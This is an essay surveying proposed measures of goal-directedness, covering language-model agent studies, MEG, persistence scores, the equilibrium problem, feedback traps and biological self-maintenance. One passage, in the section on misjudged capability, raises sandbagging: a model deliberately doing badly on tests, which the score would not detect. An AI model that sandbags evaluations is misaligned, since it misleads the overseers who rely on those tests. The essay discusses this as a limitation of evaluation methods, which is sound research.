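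In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a language model's behaviour against a stated goal. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in grids of various sizes and counted how many of its moves were optimal. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

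The study also shows how to estimate a language model's policy, which all these measures require. The model reasons in writing before it moves, and by the end of its reasoning it gives one move a probability close to 1. But the reasoning can differ between runs and lead to different moves, so Arghal and colleagues ran the model repeatedly on each grid and counted how often it made each move. If they had used the final probabilities instead, the model would have seemed almost deterministic.

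In one test the grid had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Its stated goal gives no reason to prefer that route, so a utility function that also gave some value to the key would probably predict its moves better.

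## What must a measure capture besides success?

Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal square in 98.9 per cent of its runs with the useless key, so its success rate alone would not have shown that the key attracted it. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have proposed five things that a measure of goal-directedness should capture besides success. The measure should restrict which goals count, and credit a goal only if it helps explain the system's behaviour. It should give higher scores to systems that adapt to new circumstances and to systems that take distant consequences into account. It should handle competence correctly, which is difficult because success depends on ability as well as effort.

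These requirements mostly summarise what people already mean by goal-directedness. One critic preferred to start from the arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous because it would pursue goals, and to look for a definition that makes those arguments work. If no such definition exists, the arguments fail. In Carnap's terms, the critic prioritised fruitfulness over similarity to existing usage.

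### Goals that explain something

If any utility function can count as a goal, a robot that only twitches counts as perfectly successful, because some utility function rewards exactly that twitching. One remedy is to allow only utility functions with a short description. This excludes most functions that merely copy out the behaviour, but it still allows some that are hardly goals in the ordinary sense, such as "choose actions whose names begin with A".

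We could also require a goal to concern the state of the world and not the system's own actions. That would exclude the twitching and the letter A, but it would also exclude a dancer whose only aim is to perform certain steps. Another suggestion is to define goals in terms of the system's own concepts. This seems closer to what we mean by a person's goals, but it requires a way to find out which concepts a system has.

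Restricting goals to simple ones that concern the world is not enough, because "reach the ground" is such a goal and a falling stone always succeeds at it. A measure must therefore also require the goal to have explanatory value. MEG and the comparison of agents with devices are both attempts to meet this requirement.

### New circumstances and distant consequences

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Suppose one mouse has learned to turn left, right and left again, while another has learned where the cheese is. Both get the cheese every day. The difference appears only when an experimenter blocks a passage, starts them from another corner, or first feeds them cheese until they have had enough. If the first mouse still runs the route when it is full, its behaviour does not depend on the value of the result.

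A test like this must not demand more than the system can do, since a mouse that fails in a flooded maze may be unable to swim. A system may also adapt well but pursue a different goal. If the cheese has always been under a lamp, a mouse may go to the lamp even after someone moves it away from the cheese. Its score for cheese would fall, although it is pursuing something as effectively as before. Testing under changed conditions, which MEG also needs, is therefore more informative when we score several possible goals.

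Success in easy conditions also doesn't show whether a system is far-sighted. In an open grid, a walker that always takes the step that looks best now arrives as quickly as one that plans its route. But suppose the goal is four squares to the east, behind a wall, and the shortest route is three squares north, four east and three south. Only seven of the planner's ten moves bring it closer to the goal. The short-sighted walker takes one step east and stops at the wall, so all its moves bring it closer. The persistence score, which measures the share of moves that bring a walker closer, would therefore rank the short-sighted walker higher, even though only the planner reaches the goal.

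Arghal and colleagues included a test of this kind, in which the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It did so in every run, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. When there was no door, it usually left the key alone. This difference is better evidence than the perfect success rate that the model fetched the key because of the door, since a general tendency to pick up keys could also have produced that success rate.

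Goal-directedness in general may not require far-sightedness. The requirement comes mainly from AI safety, where many feared outcomes involve long-term plans, such as acquiring resources for later use. A thermostat responds only to the present temperature, and a bacterium compares concentrations over a few seconds. Reporting far-sightedness separately seems better than lowering a system's score for having a short-term goal.

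### Ability and effort

Competence can mean being able to reach a goal in many circumstances or reaching it efficiently. Under the proposed requirement, a goal-directed system needs only a minimum of the first kind of competence, but more goal-directed systems should be more efficient. However, efficiency is also partly a measure of ability. A beginner at chess may be trying just as hard to win as a grandmaster but plays less efficiently.

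In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Let R be the system's performance on a task, R₀ the performance of a system that acts at random, and R_c the best performance possible with the system's actual capabilities. The score is

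GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) ÷ (E[R_c] − E[R₀]),

where E is again the expected value. A system scores 0 if it does no better than chance, 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities, and less than 0 if it does worse than chance.

In one task, for example, a model must divide blocks into two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible. In one run, the blocks were 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 centimetres high. Each of the three possible divisions leaves one block alone as the lower tower, so choosing at random gives an average lower-tower height of 7.88 centimetres.

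Suppose a weak system can think of only two of the three divisions, chosen at random, and picks the better one. It finds the best division two times in three and otherwise gets 7.91, for an average of 8.87. Since it could not have done better, its GD is 1. A strong system could think of all three and get 9.35, but it stops after two. It also averages 8.87, so raw success does not distinguish between the two systems, but its GD is (8.87 − 7.88) ÷ (9.35 − 7.88), or about 0.67.

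Everitt and colleagues tested language models in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks. They used four main tasks and separately tested the abilities each task requires.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks with an inaccurate instrument and build the highest possible tower of two | Estimating a height |
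| Cognitive Effort | Name the best division into two towers, given the heights | Listing divisions, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Build the two towers despite random errors and distracting text | As for Cognitive Effort, plus building |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

To estimate R_c for Information Gathering, they asked each model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size when measuring every block and always used the two blocks that seemed highest. The average over 10,000 simulations estimated how the model would perform if it measured as well during the whole task as it did when measuring was its only task.

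They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest. Both seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on the Information Gathering and Combined tasks, though the difference was within the margin of error. Most of the other models fell short more clearly.

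Everitt and colleagues emphasise that most models do not fully use their capabilities. A commenter on *GDM paper*, a forum discussion of their study, put the scores of the two best models above 95 per cent and that of GPT-4 above 70 per cent. The commenter argued that these scores were already close to the maximum, so the test could not show whether later models were more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both points are fair, and the second matters more now that much stronger models exist.

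The models often fell short because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. The instrument's typical error was 10 per cent, so measuring an 8-centimetre block and a 9-centimetre block once each identifies the taller one about 80 per cent of the time. Nine measurements of each raise that to about 99 per cent. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but it continued without doing so and did not build the best towers.

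The longer conversation could also explain the worse performance, since language models often do worse when they have more text to keep track of. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain the worse performance.

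Real models behaved like the weak and strong systems on the Plan and Execute task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes but scored very high on goal-directedness, because they built about as well during the whole task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when tested on building alone but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so they scored lower.

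The models ranked similarly across the four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, their ranking also matched how persistently they rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score measures something fairly stable about a model, at least in Blocksworld. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on Information Gathering, but not to the level predicted from its separately tested ability.

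### When capability is misjudged

In the example with three blocks, suppose a tester thinks a system can find only two of the three divisions, but it can find all three. The system's GD is then (9.35 − 7.88) ÷ (8.87 − 7.88), or about 1.5. Everitt and colleagues treat any score above 1 as a sign that the tester misjudged the system's capability.

The opposite error is harder to notice. A system that could find all three divisions but always stops after two, even in the separate test, looks the same as the weak system and scores 1. The method therefore assumes that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones, so that even a weakly goal-directed system will show what it can do on a small task. The commenter on *GDM paper* thought a surprisingly low score might be a sign of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but the score would not reveal this if the system also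 did badly on the tests of its separate abilities.

Other problems make goal-directedness look too low. A model may have each ability but be unable to combine them, which would be a failure of planning. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models almost always had the right general approach, although they needed a hint that their first division might not be the best. A model may also be pursuing a different goal, such as keeping its answers short if its training encouraged that. Taking one measurement per block may serve that goal well, just as an animal may save energy instead of searching for more food.

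Rajcic and Søgaard think accounting for ability might also solve some of the problems they found with MEG. In one of their examples, a stone replaces the mouse. Because the stone cannot move, its best possible behavior is the same as random behavior, so R_c equals R₀ and GD is undefined (zero divided by zero). This is better than calling the stone perfectly goal-directed, but we still need a separate rule for systems with no relevant capabilities.

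### A profile of scores for every goal

Another proposal from AI safety gives several numbers for each possible goal instead of a single score. It starts with a finite set of deterministic environments and a program that chooses actions. A goal specifies which states the program should reach in each environment. The goal's shortest description must be shorter than the program's, to exclude goals that merely copy the program's behaviour. This requirement may also exclude the goals of very simple systems such as thermostats, whose goals and mechanisms are about equally simple.

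Each goal that remains gets four numbers between 0 and 1:

- complexity, which is higher for goals with longer descriptions;
- generalisation, the share of starting states from which the program reaches the goal, among those from which it is possible, minus a correction for easy goals;
- efficiency, the number of steps that the best policy needs divided by the number that the program takes, averaged over the cases in which the program succeeds;
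- explainability, which depends on how closely the program's actions match those that a policy trained to pursue the goal would favour.

Another number measures how well a simple mechanical model predicts the program, for comparison with explainability. The profile covers most of the five requirements, but leaves out far-sightedness and does not separate ability from effort.

The formula behind explainability is also flawed because it can give different results for the same preferences. It calculates the loss from an action by subtracting the action's value from that of the best action, then dividing by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 2 and the program chooses one worth 1, the loss is 0.5. Adding 8 to every value changes no preference, but the loss becomes (10 − 9) ÷ 10, or 0.1. A critic argued that such choices of formula were arbitrary, and the proposer accepted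 that the intuitions behind the proposal did not single one out.

The walkers on the number line show that the proposal's extension to stochastic systems, which is presented as straightforward, is not enough. The extension replaces reaching the goal with the probability of eventually reaching it, and the number of steps with the expected number. Explainability is assessed by comparing probability distributions instead of single actions.

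Because the environments must be finite, suppose there is a wall 1,000 units from zero. From 100 units away, the seeker, the drifter and even the avoider will reach zero with probability 1, though the avoider will take an astronomically long time. The correction for easy goals hardly helps, because it subtracts only 1 divided by the number of steps after which a random mover has probably arrived. Half of all drifters arrive within about 22,000 steps, so if "probably" means a probability of one half, the correction is about 0.00005, and the drifter scores 0.99995 for generalisation.

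Efficiency does separate the walkers. The seeker scores 100/2,500, or 0.04, and the drifter scores about 100/190,000, or 0.0005, although the drifter's score depends on where the wall is. If the measure counted only successes, as the deterministic version does, avoiders on an endless line would score at least as high as seekers, because the few that arrive take no more steps on average. The plasticity score had the same problem.

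Measuring explainability requires comparing distributions. A policy trained to reach zero might always step towards it, while the seeker steps away 48 per cent of the time. Relative entropy, which Garrabrant used for this comparison, is infinite when the seeker takes a step that the trained policy never takes. Reversing the order of the two distributions gives finite values of 0.65 for the seeker, 0.69 for the drifter and 0.73 for the avoider, using natural logarithms. A stochastic version of the profile therefore needs a time limit, a rule for failed runs and a choice of comparison, each of which can change the scores.

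### Evidence from inside the system

Behaviour alone may not show whether a system failed because it did not pursue the goal or because it was wrong about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues looked for GPT-OSS-20B's beliefs in its internal activity. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from this activity whether each grid square contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. The probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average but was much less accurate about walls.

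Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves for the grid that the probe had decoded. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal for this grid. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal in the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

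The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. In an open grid, two of the four moves are usually optimal wherever the goal is, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make about half of the model's mistakes count as optimal. Also, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, slightly more than on the decoded one. If the decoded grid exactly matched the model's beliefs, we would expect the reverse. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe's imprecision about where the model and the goal are. Allowing several possible positions for each raised the share of optimal moves above that for the real grid, but it also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.

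They also found signs of planning. A second kind of probe, applied to the model's activity before it began to reason in writing, predicted its next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. After the reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the next move (66.5 per cent, up from 41.5) but worse at predicting sequences of five or more. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell, from 75 to 60 per cent. The model may have replaced a rough picture of the grid with a decision about what to do next.

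A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test whether the model used what their probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the maps had no effect, so the experiments do not show that the decoded maps guide the model's moves.

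*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides this kind of causal evidence for another system, a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning method. The paper uses probes to identify internal plans that predicted the long-term effects of the network's actions, and interventions to confirm that these plans affected what it did. As the plans emerged in training, the network also began to benefit from extra computing time before acting. This is more direct evidence of far-sightedness than a high success rate, which a network could also achieve by memorising good reactions to common positions.

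Internal evidence does not settle exactly which goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard objected to MEG on the grounds that a goal can always be made more specific, and this objection applies to probes too. For example, a plan to push a box onto a marked square may serve the goal of solving the puzzle or of solving it in as few moves as possible.

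## Can a measure tell purpose from settling into equilibrium?

The marble in the bowl has both plasticity and persistence, although hardly anyone would call it goal-directed. Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes such systems the "equilibrium problem". An equilibrium system tends towards a steady state, which may be rest or a regular cycle, such as the swing of a frictionless pendulum. The condition can't exclude all equilibrium systems, because some, like the one that regulates water in the blood, are goal-directed.

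Nagel admitted that if persistence and plasticity were the criteria for goal-directedness, "well nigh all processes" would qualify and the concept would be superfluous. Bedau adds that these criteria would assign the wrong goals to faulty systems. For example, a thermostat stuck on would be directed towards an overheated room, because the room's temperature settles there.

Whether an equilibrium state is a goal shouldn't depend on whether people take an interest in it. If goals required human interest, nothing would have had a goal before humans existed, and a species that nobody ever discovers would have none. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal.

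### Pendulums with extra parts

Nagel hoped to exclude pendulums and marbles by requiring independent variables. Bedau finds it unclear which variables he meant, so he tries several versions.

Requiring any two independent variables is too weak a test of goal-directedness, because a pendulum can pass it without having a goal. A simple pendulum fails, but one whose bob hangs from a rubber band passes, because the band's length varies with temperature. A pendulum hung from a balloon also passes, because gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises.

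Requiring two independent *restoring* forces excludes both of these, since only gravity pulls the bob back. But a steel bob with a magnet beneath it has two such forces and is still only a pendulum. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, but it would also exclude a real goal-directed system, since the kidneys and muscles respond separately to the concentration of water in the blood.

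Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbances excludes pendulums, but it also excludes every working regulator, so Nagel made an exception for a balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that a bowl with a marble in it brings about a balance too, since the marble no longer rolls back if someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides.

A defender of Nagel could point out that detaching a Watt governor leaves an engine and a set of arms that both still work, whereas shattering the bowl removes the restoring force. This difference seems important, but it concerns how the parts are connected, so relying on it adds a condition to Nagel's.

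Finally, Bedau considers requiring that the connection between disturbance and response not be simple and direct. He imagines a pendulum with a balloon, a rubber band and an electromagnet, hung from a second pendulum. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature. The connection is now very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

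### Bedau's appeal to value

Bedau concludes that systems such as a marble settling in a bowl lack goals because their behaviour is of no value to anything. He then imagines a creature that keeps its balance using a marble in a bowl inside its body, and people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system.

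Bedau uses "value" to mean a benefit to something that has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant because the plant can be better or worse off, whatever anyone else wants. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water, but it has no interests, so the water does not benefit it. He considers value necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient. He also allows that the behaviour may have no actual value, as long as an appropriate person believed or intended it to have some.

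If he is right, no measure of movement can solve the equilibrium problem, because the marble moves the same way whether or not it benefits anyone. But his examples don't isolate value. Making the marble useful also adds feedback, because the creature has to sense where the marble is and shift its weight accordingly. Bedau replies that putting the marble in a larger system is not enough to give it a goal, since a planetary system can contain simple equilibrium systems without having a goal. But no part of a planetary system acts as a sensor. He mentions accounts based on internal feedback only in a note, where he says without further argument that similar conclusions apply to them.

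A case with feedback but no benefit would be a better test. Suppose lightning fused scrap metal into a working thermostat, which now keeps an empty shed at 20 degrees. Nobody intended this and nothing benefits from it, so on Bedau's view the thermostat has no goal. Intuitions will probably differ, but it would be odd if an identical thermostat from a shop had a goal and this one did not.

Bedau also opposes quantitative accounts, but his examples count mainly against purely descriptive ones. Benefits vary in size, so a quantitative measure could include them. However, the size of a benefit would not measure how strongly a system is directed towards it. A bacterium may climb two gradients equally persistently even if one leads to much better food.

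### Perfect scores for a marble

The problem remains when we measure goal-directedness by degree. Suppose we fill the bowl with syrup so thick that the marble creeps down the side and stops at the bottom without overshooting. Every move brings it closer, so its persistence score is 1. If we measure distance along the surface of the bowl, its path is as long as its starting distance, so its plasticity score is also 1. The filmed bacteria scored lower on both measures, with a persistence of about 0.04 and a plasticity of 0.50 or 0.71, depending on the goal line.

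In a smooth bowl without syrup, the marble would swing past the bottom many times and spend only slightly more than half its time approaching it, so its persistence would be close to 0. By this measure, adding syrup therefore makes an apparently aimless marble perfectly goal-directed.

Scores based on results have the same problem. If the bottom is one of 1,024 equally likely places where the marble could end up, the marble's optimisation power is 10 bits. We could apply these measures only to systems we already accept as goal-directed, as Lee and McShea did, but then the measures would not explain why we leave out the marble.

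### One equation for a particle and a thermostat

Randomness does not help to separate the two kinds of system. Consider a microscopic bead in water. A spring-like force pulls it towards a point while water molecules jostle it. Such a force creates a potential well, which works like a bowl: the further the bead is from the centre, the more energy it has to lose. Now consider a thermostat that adjusts a heater in proportion to the error, while people and sunlight add heat at random. Let x be the bead's distance from the centre, or the room's difference from 20 degrees. Both can obey the equation

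dx = −kx dt + s dW.

Here dx is the change in x over a very short time dt, k is the strength of the return towards zero, s is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random amount with mean 0 and variance dt. In the long run, x varies around zero with a standard deviation of s/√(2k).

If k and s are the same for both, every record of x is equally probable for the bead and the thermostat. Any measure that takes only such records as input must therefore give both systems the same score.

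The same thing can happen with two rooms. Suppose both average 20 degrees when it is 10 outside, but one has thick walls and a thermostat, while the other has thin walls and a heater with a constant output.

| | Thick walls, thermostat | Thin walls, constant heater |
|---|---|---|
| Extra heat lost through the walls per degree above 20 | 0.1 kW | 0.5 kW |
| Reduction in heating per degree above 20 | 0.4 kW | 0 |
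| Total correction per degree | 0.5 kW | 0.5 kW |
| Room temperature after someone brings in a 1 kW lamp | 22 degrees | 22 degrees |
| Room temperature if it falls to 0 outside | 18 degrees | 10 degrees |

If the two rooms have the same heat capacity and the same random disturbances, their temperatures fluctuate in the same way while the weather stays constant. Bringing in a lamp doesn't distinguish them either, but a change in the weather does, because it affects the thin-walled room much more. An observer who wants to find the thermostat must therefore disturb the rooms in a way that affects them differently.

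Physicists have built feedback systems that imitate potential wells. In a feedback trap, a camera tracks a small particle in a fluid and a computer applies a force that pushes the particle back towards a chosen point. Jun and Bechhoefer (2012), in *Virtual potentials for feedback traps*, used calculations and simulations to find out how closely this imitates a real potential well. If each update corrects a fraction α of the particle's displacement, then

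xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − αxₙ + ξₙ,

where ξₙ is the random push from the fluid during that update. The variance of the particle's position is 2/(2 − α) times what it would be in the corresponding real well. The difference is about 5 per cent when α is 0.1 and 82 per cent when α is 0.9. A delay of one update raises the first figure to 16 per cent and makes the variance about 13 times as large in the second case. The extra variance comes from overcorrection. It almost disappears if the particle's return to the centre takes much longer than an update, a condition that *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) also gives.

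Dago, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual potential created by a feedback loop*, experimented with a tiny vibrating beam. Their feedback switched an electric force between two values whenever the beam crossed a threshold, which created two wells with a barrier between them. Switching late, even by 32 millionths of a second, took energy out of the beam and cooled it, while measurement noise caused early switching and warmed it. After they corrected these faults, the beam's positions and velocities had the same statistical distributions as in a physical double well.

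In both studies, only the feedback's imperfections were visible in the motion. A measure that treated these imperfections as signs of purpose would rank a poor controller above a good one.

Some measures use more than a record of movements. MEG, for example, requires a causal model that specifies which variable is a decision and what the alternatives are. If the modeller gives the thermostat a choice of heater settings but gives the marble only one option at each moment, the marble scores zero because of that assumption.

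### Accepting the marble

One reply is that the marble is goal-directed in a minimal sense. *Attractors*, an entry in the online reference Principia Cybernetica Web, defines an attractor as a region of possible states that a system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller such region. Its example is a pendulum that comes to rest at its lowest point. Elsewhere, the site describes a goal as a set of acceptable states "similar to an attractor", such as a body temperature between about 35 and 40 degrees.

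This definition of an attractor needs changing for stochastic systems, because noise will eventually carry the bead out of any limited region around the centre, and the only region it can never leave is the whole line. We could instead define the attractor by where the bead would go without noise, or by where it spends most of its time. We could then measure goal-directedness by the speed of return, k, or by the range of starting points from which the system returns. The marble would not be a minimal case under either measure, since making the bowl steeper or wider would raise its score.

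Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* defines a goal more narrowly, as a *far-from-equilibrium* attractor. A system far from equilibrium in this sense needs a continuing flow of energy or matter, so a marble at rest seems not to qualify. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) applies related ideas to networks of chemical reactions that maintain themselves, and defines perturbations, actions and goals for them. A measure based on Heylighen's account could combine a system's ability to recover with the energy this requires. But a candle flame also uses energy and regains its shape after a draught, and hardly anyone would call it goal-directed.

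Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, object that if goals were simply attractors, no system could fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal. The main goal of every living thing would then be to die. They also note that achieving a goal often ends its attraction, as when an animal has drunk enough and turns to something else. They still describe goals as attractors, but as temporary ones that the system's own activity creates and changes.

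### Control from inside

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed but say it has hardly any agency. In their theory, a goal-directed system is a small entity that moves within a larger field that directs it, as polarised light in the sky directs a dung beetle. Agency requires a similar arrangement inside the system, such as brain activity that directs the muscles. A system generally has more agency the more of these internal levels it has and the more of them work in parallel.

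Calling the rock "minimally" goal-directed fits badly with the persistence and plasticity scores that McShea helped to devise, since a falling rock would score 1 on both. Counting internal levels would rank the bacterium above the rock, but it also has odd results. Babcock and McShea say that a hurricane has some agency, because its rotation directs its eye. They also say that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because nothing external is directing it, and that a dung beetle gains agency when an experimenter covers its eyes, even though it can no longer find its way from the dung pile. They accept these consequences, but this means their measure of agency cannot also measure goal-directedness.

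Another way to measure internal control is to cut a signal and see how much of the correction remains. In the thick-walled room, cutting the thermostat's signal reduces the correction from 0.5 to 0.1 kilowatts per degree, so 80 per cent of the correction depends on the signal. In the thin-walled room, that share is zero. Powers made a similar check when he covered the cursors with cardboard. But slicing the sides off the bowl removes all the marble's correction, so we need a reason not to count the bowl's shape as a signal.

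Energy may provide a way to tell purpose from settling into equilibrium. The marble rolls back using energy from the flick that lifted it, whereas a thermostat controls heat from another source. The electromagnet in Bedau's elaborate pendulum also draws on outside energy, but its strength does not depend on where the bob is, while a thermostat's heating depends on the temperature of the room. Requiring that a system's state control energy from outside excludes the marble and all of Bedau's pendulums and includes the feedback trap. However, this condition may also include some natural processes without goals. If a warm sea produces clouds that block sunlight and cool the water, the sea's temperature also controls energy from outside.

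### Models of the future

Other writers reserve the more advanced kinds of goal-directedness for systems that anticipate the results of their actions. Some use the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes living things as if they were minimising free energy, an upper limit on how surprising their sensations are according to a model of what causes them. A simple regulator reduces this quantity from moment to moment. A planner also compares the free energy it expects from different courses of action, as someone does when they turn on the heating an hour before guests arrive. The measure would then be the temporal depth of the system's model, which is how far into the future it extends.

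Temporal depth can distinguish people from marbles, but it can't distinguish an ordinary thermostat from a marble because neither has any. A bacterium that only compares present and recent concentrations may also have none.

It can also be impossible to see in the movements themselves. Suppose that a planner chooses a rate of correction u, so that dx = u dt + s dW, and wants to minimise the long-run average of qx² + ru². The number q is the penalty for error and r is the penalty for effort. If the planner uses the rule u = −kx, the average of x² is s²/(2k) and the average cost is

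(s²/2)(q/k + rk),

which is lowest when k = √(q/r). A standard result in control theory is that no other rule does better, however far ahead the planner looks. The ideal planner therefore behaves exactly like a proportional thermostat, or a bead in a potential well, with this value of k.

To cancel the delay in the feedback loop of the vibrating beam experiment, Dago and colleagues used the beam's speed to estimate when it would cross the threshold. Adding this very short prediction made the beam behave *more* like a passive system.

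### Self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Rama base goals on how living things maintain themselves. An organism uses energy to keep producing the parts it depends on, and those parts rely on one another. If the heart stops pumping, the organs that depend on it begin to fail, and so does the heart. In this sense a process can go wrong for the organism, which could supply the benefit that Bedau thought was missing from the marble. Their account also suggests a reply to his vortex example, since a vortex maintains its shape but does not produce its own parts.

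They apply the same idea to behaviour. Habits support one another, and smaller goals serve larger ones, the highest being to maintain the whole network of habits. To be goal-directed, behaviour must start in relation to a goal, and the system must be able to compensate for disturbances or try another method. The behaviour must also end suitably, in success, a further attempt or a sensible decision to give up. Blindly repeating the same failed movement does not count. A measure could record how often a system changes its method after a failure and stops after a success. The marble would score poorly on this measure, and so would a thermostat, because it has only one method and never finishes.

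Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a simpler test of which biological entities are candidates for having goals. They imagine moving an entity to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could still maintain itself and, where this applies, reproduce. Most organisms, many cells and whole bee colonies could. A human gene could not, because it needs a particular position among the machinery that copies it, and neither could most organs, because they would need careful reconnection. But some pieces of DNA that carry instructions for their own copying do pass.

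We could turn this test into a measure by estimating the probability that an entity survives such a move. The result would depend on which environment we chose, as Bourrat and Barron acknowledge for their own test. The measure would also have to distinguish entities that maintain themselves from those that merely last, since a glass marble would survive most moves better than a bacterium. Even then, it would show how well an entity survives, not how strongly it pursues any particular goal.

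Bourrat and Barron limit their test to biological systems. A self-maintenance criterion applied more widely would exclude the thermostat and the torpedo, which do not repair or reproduce themselves. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a project page from the research centre CLEA, calls survival the primary goal but still counts thermostats as goal-directed. The goals of such devices could instead come from the people who make and use them, but accepting this would mean abandoning the system-property view, which disregards a designer's intentions.

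## Can a number replace the yes-or-no question?

Cooks and engineers rarely ask whether something is warm when they can measure its temperature. People still need the word "warm", but temperature has replaced it for many purposes. A score could replace "goal-directed" in the same way if it had the features that make temperature so useful.

Physicists agree on which things have a temperature, and they don't need to decide first whether those things are warm. A cup of tea has a temperature, for example, but a single molecule of tea does not. Temperature also puts things in a stable order. Mercury and alcohol thermometers rank two baths in the same order, and the ranking can be checked independently because heat flows from the warmer bath to the cooler one. A thermometer filled with water would sometimes fail this check. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C and then expands, so the thermometer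 would give about the same reading at 1°C as at 7°C.

Temperature also has a meaningful zero on the Kelvin scale, the lowest possible temperature. Zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water, so a bath at 40 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 20. Finally, the same scale applies to soup, air and steel.

Before anyone can score goal-directedness, they have to decide which systems the score applies to, and that is already difficult. Lee and McShea apply their score only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Without this restriction, a marble creeping through syrup would get a perfect score. If Bedau is right that goals require a benefit, records of a system's movements aren't enough to decide whether it should be included. Biologists don't agree on what to include either. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) include blood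 clotting, which they think earlier accounts had not considered and might exclude. They want to describe what goal-directed activity is like before asking what mechanism explains it. Requiring memory and learning in the definition, for example, would prejudge whether birds build nests that way or by following simple rules.

Rankings by goal-directedness also have no independent check like the one heat flow provides for temperature. The nearest substitute is agreement between different tests, such as the similar rankings of language models across the four Blocksworld tasks. But a test may not measure the same thing in different systems. Psychologists sometimes measure persistence by how long people keep trying to solve an anagram that has no solution. A language model might also continue for a long time, but *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* warns that models can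 get stuck in a loop when a task makes them repeat the same output. A model stuck in this way would get a high score because of repetition rather than persistence.

### Four mice

Four mice choose between left and right, with cheese on one side. The first three can smell which side the cheese is on. The first goes towards it with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.2. The third makes ten independent choices and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.6 each time. The fourth always goes to the side where it thinks it smells cheese, but it is right only 80 per cent of the time.

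| Mouse | Persistence | Total MEG (nats) | MEG per choice | Ability-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Towards the cheese, 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.6 |
| Ten choices at 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Poor nose, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |

The first two mice have the same MEG but opposite persistence scores. This disagreement is mostly a matter of convention, because MEG ignores the direction of a bias unless we add a minus sign for results worse than chance. If we say the second mouse's goal is to avoid cheese, its persistence is 0.6 and the two measures agree. Lee and McShea interpret negative scores as randomness, which would be wrong for this mouse. Their negative scores came mostly from small samples, but a mouse that got the cheese only 200 times in 1,000 trials would be 19 standard deviations below chance.

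The third mouse has the highest total MEG and, apart from the cheese-avoider, the lowest persistence. Total MEG is like heat, since it adds up over choices, while persistence is like temperature. A warm bath contains more heat than a cup of boiling water because it holds more water, although the cup is hotter. Total MEG measures how much evidence the mouse has given of a bias towards cheese, so ten weak choices can outweigh one strong one. To measure how strong the bias is, we should use persistence or the MEG per choice.

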